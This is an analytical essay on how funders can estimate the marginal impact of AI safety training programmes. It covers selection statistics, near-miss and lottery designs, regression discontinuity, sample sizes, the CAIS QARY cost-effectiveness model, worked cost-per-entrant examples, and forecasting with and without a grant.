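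A mentor's ranking is also only a prediction. In three earlier cohorts, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted. Cohort 10.0 had no such ratings when the analysis appeared, so nobody could yet tell whether the 13 added applicants did as well as the rest.

The 63 people on the waiting list are probably the best evidence about extra places at MATS. Mentors had already said they would take them, so with enough money and mentor time, MATS could have made 50% more offers without going below the mentors' standard. A small programme can give a funder the same information by reporting how many more applicants it would have admitted with more places.

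### What application scores can predict

The effective altruism student group at Yale tested its selection process and concluded that it hadn't helped. Interviewers scored applicants to its fellowship, an introductory discussion course, on six criteria, and the group admitted the 15 or so with the highest totals. It later ranked the participants in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by how involved they had become. The correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group reasoned that if scores didn't predict involvement among the people it had admitted, the last person admitted was probably no better than the first one rejected. It planned to start admitting everyone who met a basic standard.

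A commenter objected that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to choose tall people. Almost everyone in the league is tall, so the remaining differences in height explain little. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

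$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants, a programme that admits the top half would find a correlation of about 0.33 among its participants, and one that admits the top 5% would find about 0.21. With only 15 participants, neither correlation would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

The Yale group replied that in some cohorts it had admitted most of the people it interviewed. This partly answers the objection, but the cohorts were tiny. For spring 2020, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the result is compatible with selection that worked very well, did nothing, or favoured the wrong people. *LSE EA's fellowship application scores* found that scores at the London School of Economics moderately predicted engagement, although applicants with high marks for open-mindedness and commitment tended to engage less.

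For a funder considering a few extra places, the Yale group's reasoning is better than the basketball comparison suggests. The funder needs to know how much applicants near the cut-off differ from each other. This matters much more than whether scores can tell the best applicant from the worst. But the group has too little data to establish how much those near the cut-off differ.

MATS's figures show the effect of restricted range in a much larger sample. Across the whole empirical track, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time, but among those who reached mentors this falls to 68%. Guessing would give 50%. The 82% overstates how well the score predicts ranking, because applicants with low scores rarely got the chance to be ranked, while the 68% understates it, because most of the weakest applicants were no longer in the pool.

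MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* comes closest to measuring *r* against performance in the programme. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. These figures are biased downward because they cover only accepted applicants, but also upward because several variables were fitted to between 55 and 67 fellows. Explaining 26% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is a reasonable guess for *r* at a carefully selected fellowship. *r* is probably lower for a course that chooses people from a short form.

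### Whether standards fall as programmes grow

Pivotal, a research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In a comment on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, its author guessed that the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same, because capacity across AI safety programmes had grown as fast as interest. The strongest applicants had probably become more exceptional.

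This is encouraging, but Pivotal's two cohorts came from different pools of applicants, whereas a funder deciding on this year's grant has to work with this year's pool. By the earlier calculation, if the fellowship with 38 places doubled in size without attracting any more applicants, the second 38 would do about 0.29 standard deviations worse than the first 38. That is only slightly more than the 0.23 for the first ten extra places, because doubling a small programme with a large pool doesn't take it very far down the list of applicants.

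MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings also held steady as the programme grew, at between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. However, different mentors rated different cohorts, and the average is not very sensitive to the quality of marginal participants. If the last tenth of a cohort were two points weaker than everyone else, the average would fall by only 0.2.

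People who know MATS well disagree about whether its participants have improved. Kidd says that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that participants' technical ability has risen. A critic who hires for the nonprofit Lightcone thinks the typical participant has become worse, because fewer understand why AI might threaten human survival. Both could be right, since Kidd is talking about research skill and the critic about judgement, which could decline unnoticed if the programme doesn't measure it.

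Some programmes have more places than good applicants. Someone who works with ML4Good described a case in which 100 people apply, 15 meet a fixed standard, and the programme runs with 15 people although it could have taken 25. Funding ten more places there would achieve nothing unless the programme lowered its standard, but funding recruitment might achieve a lot.

### Comparing near misses with the last people admitted

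Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those admitted can also show how many people would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a September 2026 review of 17 programmes, points out that all 17 already hold the scores and contact details needed for this comparison.

Before sending out decisions, the operator saves the final ranked list and marks, say, the last 20 people admitted and the first 20 rejected. It writes down what will count as entering the field and when it will check, perhaps 18 months after the programme ends. On that date, someone who doesn't know which group each person belongs to looks up all 40. Public profiles are better than a survey because rejected applicants have little reason to reply. The difference between the two groups' entry rates is the estimated effect of a place.

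Comparing accepted and rejected applicants gives the right estimate only if both groups would have done equally well with the same treatment. The accepted group would probably have done slightly better, because the programme chose them for a reason, so a simple comparison tends to overstate the programme's effect. An operator can check for differences in what was recorded at the time of application, such as research experience. But if an interviewer's enthusiasm decided the close cases, those records won't capture it.

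Dropping people who declined an offer from the admitted group can also bias the comparison with rejected applicants. It may remove the people with the best alternatives while leaving similar people among the rejected. The operator should count everyone who received an offer as admitted, whether or not they attended.

Even a well-run comparison of 20 admitted and 20 rejected applicants gives only a rough estimate of a programme's effect. If nine of those admitted and six of those rejected enter the field, the estimated effect is an increase of 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point decrease to a 45-point increase.

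### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity design uses everybody's scores and estimates the jump in results at the cut-off. The simplest version fits a straight line on each side:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta(s_i - c) + \gamma D_i(s_i - c) + \varepsilon_i$$

*Y* is 1 if a person enters the field and 0 otherwise, *s* is the person's score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for people at or above it. The slopes *β* and *γ* account for applicants with higher scores being more likely to enter the field anyway. *τ* is the jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of a place on a marginal applicant, the kind an additional grant would pay for.

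This removes the main bias in the near-miss comparison, as long as people's prospects change smoothly with their scores and nothing else changes at the cut-off. It fails if staff adjust scores to admit a favourite, because the people just above the cut-off then differ from those just below in ways the scores don't show. It also needs a single numerical ranking that the programme mostly follows, which a small programme lacks if it settles its last five places in a meeting.

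MATS's selection process shows how the method can fail in practice. Each stream makes its own ranking, so the last stage has no single cut-off. The earlier score does have one, but passing it only gives an applicant a chance of a place. If passing raises that chance by ten percentage points, and a place raises the chance of entering the field by another ten, the expected jump at the cut-off is one percentage point. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000 people on each side, even in a simple comparison of two groups.

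### A lottery among borderline applicants

A lottery needs weaker assumptions than either of the other methods. A programme with 20 places could admit its top 12 applicants, draw lots among the next 16 for the remaining eight places, and reject everyone else. Because chance alone decides who wins the draw, any later difference between winners and losers beyond what chance would produce comes from the programme. The operator needs only a record of who was in the draw, who won, and what all 16 did afterwards.

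A funder could pay for the eight places on the condition that the operator fills them this way, so that the grant also produces evidence about its own marginal impact.

Many programmes would resist choosing applicants by lottery. Kidd argues that MATS can't impose fellows on its mentors, who volunteer their time and choose the people they work with, and that a slightly worse cohort is a serious loss when the field may have only a few years left. His argument is strongest for the top applicants, who can be admitted without a lottery. Near the cut-off, how much a lottery weakens the cohort depends on how well the programme can rank people, and the effect is small if the ranking there is mostly noise. Some applicants may still feel that losing a lottery is unfair, though telling them about it before they apply should help.

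Lotteries can also fail if losing applicants get the same training elsewhere, or if the operator loses touch with more losers than winners. Their results apply only to borderline applicants, but those are the people whose places an additional grant would pay for.

Programmes with a strong waiting list could offer everyone in the draw a place and choose at random who starts first. The Yale group had already promised places in later cohorts to good applicants it couldn't fit in. Those who start later serve as a comparison group until their turn comes, which may be only six months later. Six months is long enough to see whether the programme speeds up a job search, but too short to see whether people would have entered the field without it.

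### How many people a comparison needs

To compare entry rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. If 30% of those admitted enter the field and 20% of those rejected do, this comes to about 290 per group. If the rates are 40% and 20%, about 80 are enough, but for 25% and 20% the number rises to about 1,100. A regression discontinuity needs even more, because it has to estimate the slopes as well. With scores spread evenly around the cut-off, it takes about four times as many people.

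A programme whose lottery admits ten applicants and turns away ten each year would need 29 years to reach 290 per group. Fifteen such programmes could reach that number together in two years, but they would have to agree on what counts as entering the field and when to check. Each programme should compare its own winners and losers before the results are combined, because applicants to a selective fellowship and to an open course have very different prospects. The combined result would be an average across the 15, so a funder could use it to judge whether places on such programmes generally help, but not whether a particular course is worth funding.

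A funder can, however, act on weaker evidence than a scientific paper would need. Suppose a grantmaker thinks a place raises the chance of entry by ten percentage points, with a standard deviation of ten. A lottery with 50 people in each group would reduce that standard deviation to about 6.5. If the lottery showed no difference between the groups, the grantmaker's best estimate should fall from ten points to about four, which could easily change a decision. A single comparison of two groups of 20 should move the estimate less, but it takes the operator only a few hours.

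### What studies of research grants have found

Economists have studied similar cut-offs in research funding with much larger samples. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) analysed all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

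That implies about 14 publications without the grant and 15 with it. Dividing the grant by all 15 gives an average of about $113,000 per publication, but the extra one cost $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, the comparison is mostly between two groups of funded researchers, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody paid for research.

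The closest parallel to a training place is a postdoctoral fellowship. In an earlier version of the study, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH fellowship also led to about one extra publication in five years, but this was an increase of about 20% for people at that stage. Newcomers may have fewer ways to replace lost support. Publications are an imperfect measure for training programmes, though, because the main uncertainty there is whether someone enters the field at all.

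*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Those who missed were more likely to produce highly cited papers over the following ten years. More of them also dropped out, so those who remained might have been more determined or able to begin with. The near-miss group still did better after the study adjusted for this, which suggests that failure may have spurred some of them on.

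An operator could easily misread results like these if it looked up only the narrowly rejected applicants who now work in AI safety. It might find them doing as well as its alumni and conclude that the programme adds nothing. That comparison would leave out the rejected applicants who gave up on the field, although keeping people like them in it may be most of what the programme achieves.

Small studies of research grants, like small studies of training, can miss useful effects. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared funded and rejected applicants in Russian medicine and found no effect, but only 46 people had received grants.

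### When rejected applicants get in somewhere else

Rejected applicants often try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for cohort 10.0 said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Of the 188 ranked people whose history was known, 86 (46%) were returning applicants. Some had probably improved, and those with little chance may not have reapplied. Either way, a group of near misses from one cohort will contain many future participants.

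Other rejected applicants go to a different programme, as the overlap between fellowships suggests. Some programmes also help the best applicants they reject. Horizon, which trains people for US policy work, invites its top rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

The difference in outcomes between the groups shrinks when some near misses train elsewhere or some accepted applicants don't attend. Suppose 95% of those offered a place attend, while 30% of the near misses get equivalent training before the follow-up. The share of people who received training then differs by only 65 percentage points between the groups. If training raises the chance of entering the field by 15 points, the comparison will show a difference of about 10 points. Dividing the observed difference by 0.65 gives the effect of training itself.

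The figure a funder should use depends on whether other applicants fill the places that near misses would have taken elsewhere. Suppose a grant adds 100 places, and 30 of the people who fill them would otherwise have trained in another programme. If that programme leaves their 30 seats empty, the grant trains only 70 more people and adds 10.5 entrants. If 30 other applicants take those seats and benefit just as much, the grant adds 15 entrants, 4.5 of whom never attended the funded programme. The higher figure is probably closer when the other programme is a fellowship, since most fellowships reject far more people than they accept, and the lower figure when it is an open online course with room to spare.

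Reapplication mainly affects timing. If half the near misses get in a year later, the gap between admitted applicants and near misses may be wide after 12 months and much narrower after three years. Both measurements are accurate, because for people who would have got in a year later, being admitted the first time mostly provides a year's head start. Operators should therefore record the date each person entered the field, and pooled studies should count each person once, at their first application.

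Rejection can also discourage people who would otherwise have kept trying. This effect belongs in the estimate for a grant that adds places, because the people who fill those places would have been rejected without it. It doesn't belong in the estimate for a grant that keeps a whole programme open, because a closed programme rejects nobody, and some of the applicants it narrowly rejected might never have been discouraged. Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones can therefore overstate the impact of keeping a programme open, even if the comparison is fair for a grant that adds places.

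## Cost-effectiveness models of training programmes

A funder can calculate a cost per entrant after estimating how many places a grant adds, how many more people enter the field and what other funders would have done. To compare that cost with a research grant, or with a programme for people at another career stage, the funder must also put a value on each entrant's work. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, by a team working for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is the most detailed public attempt to do this, and compares four student programmes. It dates from July 2023, and CAIS had already replaced one of the four by then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it makes every assumption explicit.

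### How the model counts a research year

The team measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). The team weights other work against this standard. For example, an hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

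For one participant, the number of QARYs over a career is

$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,g(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

Here *s* combines the chance of getting each kind of research job with that job's weight, and *a* is ability relative to the average. Inside the integral, *t* is the number of years since the programme began, *h* the fraction of a working year spent on research, *r* the topic's relevance, *g* productivity relative to the person's peak, *d* the discount for later work, and *k* the probability that the person still works in AI.

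The team calculates *Q* with the programme and without it. For *N* participants and a cost of *C* million dollars, cost-effectiveness is

$$\frac{N\,(Q_{\text{with}} - Q_{\text{without}})}{C}$$

The formula puts conversions and accelerations on the same scale, since someone who would have started later anyway has a larger *Q* without the programme. But it has no term for other funders, and it counts only technical research, so a good policy course would score close to zero.

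The team's first example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They would start in two years and work until year 60. The programme's only effect is to move them from research with no safety relevance to adversarial robustness. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, 11.6 for the group, and 58 per $1 million.

That example doesn't discount future research. The full model counts research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, the same programme would produce about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58.

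### What the team found

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high school students that came with a scholarship. MLSS was CAIS's own summer course on machine learning safety for undergraduates. The student group is a composite of several well-funded groups at top universities, and the stipends went to undergraduates working on safety research. The team added its assumptions in stages, which shows how much each one contributes:

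| QARYs per $1 million | Atlas | MLSS course | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants only | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| With chances of a research career | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| With ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| With productivity, leaving AI and discounting (final) | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The final figure for stipends is about 72 times the one for Atlas. Most of that difference already appears in the first row, which implies that Atlas cost nearly $80,000 per student and stipends about $2,000. A funder could have ranked the two the same way by dividing each budget by the number of students.

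Adding ability and relevance multiplies the results by four to nine. The team gave most students roughly average ability, so nearly all of the increase comes from relevance, CAIS's opinion about which research matters. The team acknowledged that two plausible views on relevance could give results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The last stage cuts the figures by a factor of 20 to 70, mostly through discounting. The team justified the 20% rate by reasoning that a research area might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It thought 30% was plausible too, and noted that some people would rather have research done later, when more advanced models exist to study. The rate has little effect on the ranking, except for the student group. That group includes PhD students who start work soon, so it comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low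 ones.

The team describes most of the inputs as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. Atlas's organisers were too busy to supply their own estimates, so the team tried to err on the generous side for Atlas, which still came last.

### What more money would do

The published results use a single budget for each student programme, but the model includes a curve for the ability of the next student as enrolment grows, so someone with the code could use it to assess an additional grant. A rougher method is to exclude fixed costs. These made up $68,000 of the student group's $350,000, and dividing its 50 QARYs by the remaining $282,000 gives about 180 QARYs per $1 million instead of 140. An additional grant would achieve this rate only if it attracted equally good students at the same cost.

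The same team did vary the budget for programmes aimed at professionals. It estimated that a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, would produce 360 QARYs for $110,000, while a version with $75,000 less prize money would produce 250 for $35,000. The larger workshop averages about 3,300 QARYs per $1 million and the smaller one about 7,000. The last $75,000 adds only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the larger workshop's average. The team set its assumptions about attendance at different budgets partly by intuition and told readers to be sceptical of them.

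### What readers questioned

Much of the discussion under the post concerned two hypothetical grants the team used for comparison. Both would pay a researcher to work on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in an AI model and set off by a trigger. The team estimated that funding a scientist for one year, at $500,000, would produce 84 QARYs, and funding a PhD student for five years, at $250,000, would produce 8.7. One commenter couldn't see how one person's year could equal more than 80 research years.

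The reply was that the scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, which gives 100 QARYs before discounting and productivity reduce it to 84. The PhD student also starts from 100 a year, but counts for a tenth as much as a scientist and is about half as productive as at their peak. Over five years, with later years discounted, the reply's rough arithmetic gives 12.5, and it put the exact figure at 8.4. (The post's own table has 8.7.)

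Another reply defended weighting a scientist at ten times a PhD student, arguing that few people become scientists and those who do probably have more than ten times the citations. Citations build up over a career, so they are weak evidence about the value of an hour's work. Still, when the team varied the gap between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about three, only the student group's result changed by a similar amount. The weight matters much more for a small course that mostly produces engineers, because it cuts the course's estimated value by 90%.

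One reader asked which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered, which came from CAIS's own views, and where the differences in ability came from. The replies did not settle this. The last commenter, who got no reply, had searched the code for the baselines' tenfold ability and asked why every ability setting was equal to one.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* concludes that the MLSS course is less cost-effective than funding researchers directly, but this depends on the scientist's ability. A scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or about 17 per $1 million, slightly below the course's 19.

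QARYs are also easy to misapply. Holton, who led the assessment of AI Safety Camp, converted a cost of $30,000 per new researcher into QARYs by assuming ten years of work each. He got 333 QARYs per $1 million, almost the same as the figure for stipends. He then learned about the discount rate, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and the low weight for engineers. When he assumed that half the new researchers became scientists and ignored the rest, his estimate fell to about 75.

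### Newer attempts

No full public replacement seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* notes that Kairos had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. One commenter asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. One of its members writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building work with direct work on safety.

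Her main quantitative evidence is a 2023 survey of people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Of 329 respondents, 60% named something her team had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. She warns that the sample came partly from capacity-building organisations, and that knowing who ran the survey may have influenced the answers. The survey also left out people who took part in these programmes and then did something else, so its results can't be used to calculate a success rate or a cost per entrant.

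*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) presents a calculator for the value of one extra early-career researcher, which a funder could use for the last step of its estimate. Its author, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that a career in AI safety ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, so someone graduating in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years. The calculator counts a new researcher's output as 0.3 of the average for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so those 3.6 years come to 1.7 years of average output.

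A single input can easily dominate the calculator's result. The calculator used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which its author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%, about 33 times higher, which would raise the calculator's result by the same factor. The author, who had used an AI model to find sources, added a warning at the top of the article but left the rest unchanged. Anyone using the calculator would do better to enter their own figures.

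### A worked case

A hypothetical part-time programme spends $200,000 a year on 100 participants, and eight of them enter AI safety because of it, at an average cost of $25,000 per entrant. Both the 8% rate and the cost per entrant are within the ranges that Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives for the camp.

The operator asks for $45,000 to add 30 places. The new places cost $1,500 each, less than the $2,000 average for existing places, but only 4% of the extra participants are expected to become counterfactual entrants. The grant is therefore expected to produce 1.2 counterfactual entrants at $37,500 each.

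The programme's average cost per entrant would hardly change. It would spend $245,000 on 9.2 entrants, or about $26,600 each, and a funder who looked only at that average a year later would think the expansion had gone well.

The grantmaker also thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else would have paid, and cautiously assumes that the money this person saves would achieve nothing. The expected gain falls to 0.84 entrants, at about $53,600 each, which is more than twice the programme's average. In general,

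$$\text{cost per entrant} = \frac{c}{e\,[1 - p\,(1-k)]}$$

where *c* is the cost of each extra place, *e* the entry rate among the people who fill them, *p* the chance that others would have paid, and *k* the value of the money they save as a fraction of what this grant achieves. For the extra places to match the existing $25,000 average, 8.6% of the new participants would have to become entrants, a higher rate than the programme manages now.

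### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Cost per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate | 4% | 10% to 1.6% | $21,400 to $133,900 |
| Cost per filled place | $1,500 | $1,000 to $2,250 | $35,700 to $80,400 |
| Chance that others would have paid | 30% | 10% to 50% | $41,700 to $75,000 |
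| Relative value of the money others save | 0% | 100% to 0% | $37,500 to $53,600 |

Both ends of the entry-rate range are Arb's figures for AI Safety Camp. Each filled place would cost $2,250 if the operator spent the whole grant but found only 20 suitable people.

An entrant would cost about $281,000 if the first three inputs all turned out badly and about $11,000 if they all turned out well, but either is unlikely. Assuming the three are independent and each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the combined 80% range is roughly $19,000 to $150,000. The entry rate matters most, accounting for about three-quarters of the spread, measured as variance on a log scale.

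A few hours' work probably won't narrow the estimate of the entry rate much, because the evidence takes years to collect, so a grantmaker need not spend three-quarters of the available time on it. An email to the other likely funder may settle the third row in a day. If there is a 30% chance of learning that the other funder will pay, the email saves an expected $13,500 of the $45,000.

These figures also leave out acceleration. If six of the 30 extra participants would have joined the field anyway and the programme brings them in six months sooner, each counts as about 12% of a conversion on the earlier ten-year assumption. Together they add 0.72 of an entrant to the original 1.2. After the same deduction for other funders, the cost falls from $53,600 to about $33,500 per entrant or equivalent. Because acceleration changes the result this much, the estimate should list it separately, even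 if the number is a guess.

Converting entrants into QARYs adds far more uncertainty. At $53,600 per entrant, $1 million funds 18.7 entrants. If each is an average scientist who starts at once and does 4.5 discounted years of work on a standard topic, the grant produces about 84 QARYs. Using the calculator's 1.7 years instead gives about 32. With 4.5 years, the CAIS weights give 8.4 QARYs if the entrants become engineers and 840 if they become scientists who work on trojans.

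This hundredfold range mostly cancels out when a funder is choosing between two similar courses, because both train the same sort of people, so cost per entrant is probably the better measure for that decision. The range doesn't cancel out when the alternative is to pay an experienced researcher's salary, and the funder then has to judge what research is worth.

### What such models leave out

#### Mentors' time

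The budget doesn't include volunteer mentors' time. If ten mentors each spent five hours a week for 12 weeks on the 30 extra participants, they would spend 600 hours in total, or 0.3 of a working year. For mentors three times as productive as an average scientist, that is 0.9 QARYs of lost research. The 1.2 new entrants would produce 5.4 QARYs at 4.5 each, so the lost research equals a sixth of the benefit. The share would be much larger in a programme with one mentor per participant.

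#### Participants who do harm

Some participants may go on to take jobs that make AI systems more powerful. Suppose the programme causes one extra participant in 100 to take such a job, and that person does as much harm as an entrant does good. The net entry rate drops from 4% to 3%, and the cost per entrant rises to about $71,400. If that person does four times as much harm, the programme's expected benefit falls to zero.

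Safety research may also do harm. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argued that much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The author suggested a 10% chance that safety work raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which reduces the expected benefit by a fifth. The commenter replied that newcomers should focus less on the size of such an adjustment than on why earlier work had gone wrong. This is good advice for programmes too, because adjusting a model does not prevent harm, but a curriculum can steer people towards research that is less likely to backfire.

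*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists other possible harms, such as misrepresenting the field's ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. An alumni survey would not capture any of these harms. The author believes the benefits of past work have been substantially larger.

#### Failed applications

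ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications for a bootcamp with about 20 places. If each application takes three hours, the unsuccessful applicants spend around 360 hours in total, or 18 for every place. An estimate of the whole programme's cost-effectiveness should include this time, but an estimate for extra places should leave most of it out, because those places go to people who have already applied.

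Operators also lose time on funding applications. If each of the 548 unsuccessful applicants to the grantmaking.ai round spent five hours on the form and valued an hour at $50, their combined time was worth $137,000, in a round that gave away $1 million. A funder can reduce the time lost by publishing clear criteria and using a short first form.

#### Short timelines

A 20% discount rate reduces the value of later work gradually, but advanced AI might make human researchers' work much less useful within a few years. One commenter on the capacity-building post, who expects very powerful AI around 2028, guessed that about half of people who start working on AI safety in the year after the comment will never catch up with AI systems at research. The author replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

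With a short deadline, the time a programme takes matters more than its entry rate. If human research stops being useful in three years, a programme that places people in six months gives each of them two and a half years of useful work. A programme that takes two years gives them only one, so it would need two and a half times the entry rate to do as much good. The same commenter thought the argument was much weaker for policy and communications work, which may stay useful for longer.

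#### Too few jobs

A new entrant may take a job that someone equally good would have filled. The calculator's author guesses that 30% of a new researcher's contribution wouldn't have happened otherwise. In the worked case, this leaves about a quarter of an additional entrant for $45,000, or nearly $179,000 per additional entrant. This adjustment changes the cost per entrant more than any in the sensitivity table.

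The author notes that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in AI safety research grows 1.25-fold, and takes this as a sign that new researchers aren't fully replaceable. It seems more like evidence of the opposite. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher triples in three years, which should make it easier for employers to find a second candidate as good as the first.

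A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* doubts that research jobs are hard to fill. The review's author suggests measuring how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and how many people apply for each one. Demand for trained people could also rise quickly. A commenter on the capacity-building post predicts a lot of new money from donors at Anthropic, which would increase demand if it pays for new teams.

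### Pulling high estimates towards a prior

The CAIS team's highest cost-effectiveness estimate was for a social event at NeurIPS, which it estimated would produce 150 QARYs for $5,200, or 29,000 per $1 million. A commenter who went through the code calculated that this was about half a research year per attendee, and found it surprising. An estimate so far above the others is more likely than most to contain a large error in the programme's favour, though a few events might be that good.

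A funder can correct for this by combining the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before seeing the model. Errors in these models multiply, so it makes sense to average on a log scale:

$$\log \hat{x} = w\log x + (1-w)\log m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* is the model's estimate, *m* is the centre of the prior, and *x̂* is the combined estimate. *τ* is how much programmes truly differ, and *σ* is the typical error in the model's estimate, both as standard deviations on the log scale. The model's estimate gets less weight, *w*, when *σ* is larger.

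Suppose similar grants produce about 20 entrants per $1 million, or $50,000 per entrant, and typically differ from that by a factor of two. A new fellowship's model predicts 200 entrants per $1 million, but could easily be wrong by a factor of four. An established course's model predicts 50, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5.

The fellowship's estimate gets a weight of 0.2, because its error is twice as large as the prior's spread on the log scale. The combined estimate is 20 × 10^0.2, or about 32 entrants per $1 million. The course's estimate gets a weight of about 0.75 and falls only to 40. The course is now ahead, although its original estimate was a quarter of the fellowship's. (These are medians. The averages, which matter more to a funder maximising expected results, are about 38 and 42.)

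Combining operators' figures with a prior corrects for random error. If operators tend to be optimistic about their own programmes, the funder should reduce their figures before combining them with the prior.

The prior can also be wrong. If programmes differ by a factor of four, as MATS's growth might suggest, the fellowship's estimate gets a weight of 0.5 and the result is 63 entrants per $1 million, compared with about 47 for the course. Two funders could therefore agree on every number in both applications and still choose differently if one thinks exceptional programmes are common and the other thinks they are rare.

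## Forecasting results with and without the grant

A model may predict that a grant will add 0.84 of an entrant, but nobody will ever be able to check that figure. A funder who wants to find out whether its estimates are any good can restate them as forecasts. It chooses an outcome that a stranger could verify on a set date, then writes down how likely that outcome is if it gives nothing, part of the request or all of it. If *P*(*g*) is the probability when the funder gives *g* dollars, a full grant of *G* adds

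$$P(G) - P(0)$$

The operator's plans for each level of funding give the forecaster something to base the figures on.

*P*(0) is the probability if this funder gives nothing, and it should account for the chance that other funders will still pay. The difference between the forecasts with and without the grant then already excludes what would have happened with their money, so a funder who also deducts for crowding out counts it twice. The funder still has to add the good that others do with any money they save.

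### What "if I fund it" has to mean

The forecasts have to compare two worlds that differ only in the funder's decision. This is easy to get wrong, because a decision to fund is also evidence that the programme is good. The funder needs what statisticians write as *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if somebody steps in and makes *X* happen, rather than *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* once you learn that *X* happened.

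Suppose a course is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong course has a 60% chance of reaching its target with the grant and 50% without it, while a weak one has 20% and 10%. The grant adds 10 percentage points in either case. The funder checks references, so it funds 80% of strong courses and 20% of weak ones. Of the courses it funds, 52% reach the target, compared with 18% of those it refuses. A forecaster who compares the two groups will credit the grant with a gain of 34 points.

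In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) describes the same mistake in conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted such markets, explains in *Decision Selection Bias* (Overcoming Bias) that this bias appears when the decision-maker knows something the forecasters don't.

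A grantmaker who has finished investigating therefore learns nothing new from her own decision. Halfway through, she can still misjudge the grant's effect, because "if I end up funding this" implies that the references turned out well. Outside forecasters are the most likely to make this mistake. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recommends including people with the decision-maker's information in the forecasting, which for a grant would mean showing forecasters the references as well as the application.

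### FutureSearch's 18 proposals

In summer 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, forecast the outcomes of 18 open AI safety proposals at three levels of funding. According to its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, AI agents searched Manifund, grantmaking.ai and organisations' own sites and found about two dozen candidates, of which the company kept 18, with requests from $50,000 to $2.9 million. The forecasts cost $57 in total, or about $3 per proposal. The tool ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal, but nobody contacted the applicants.

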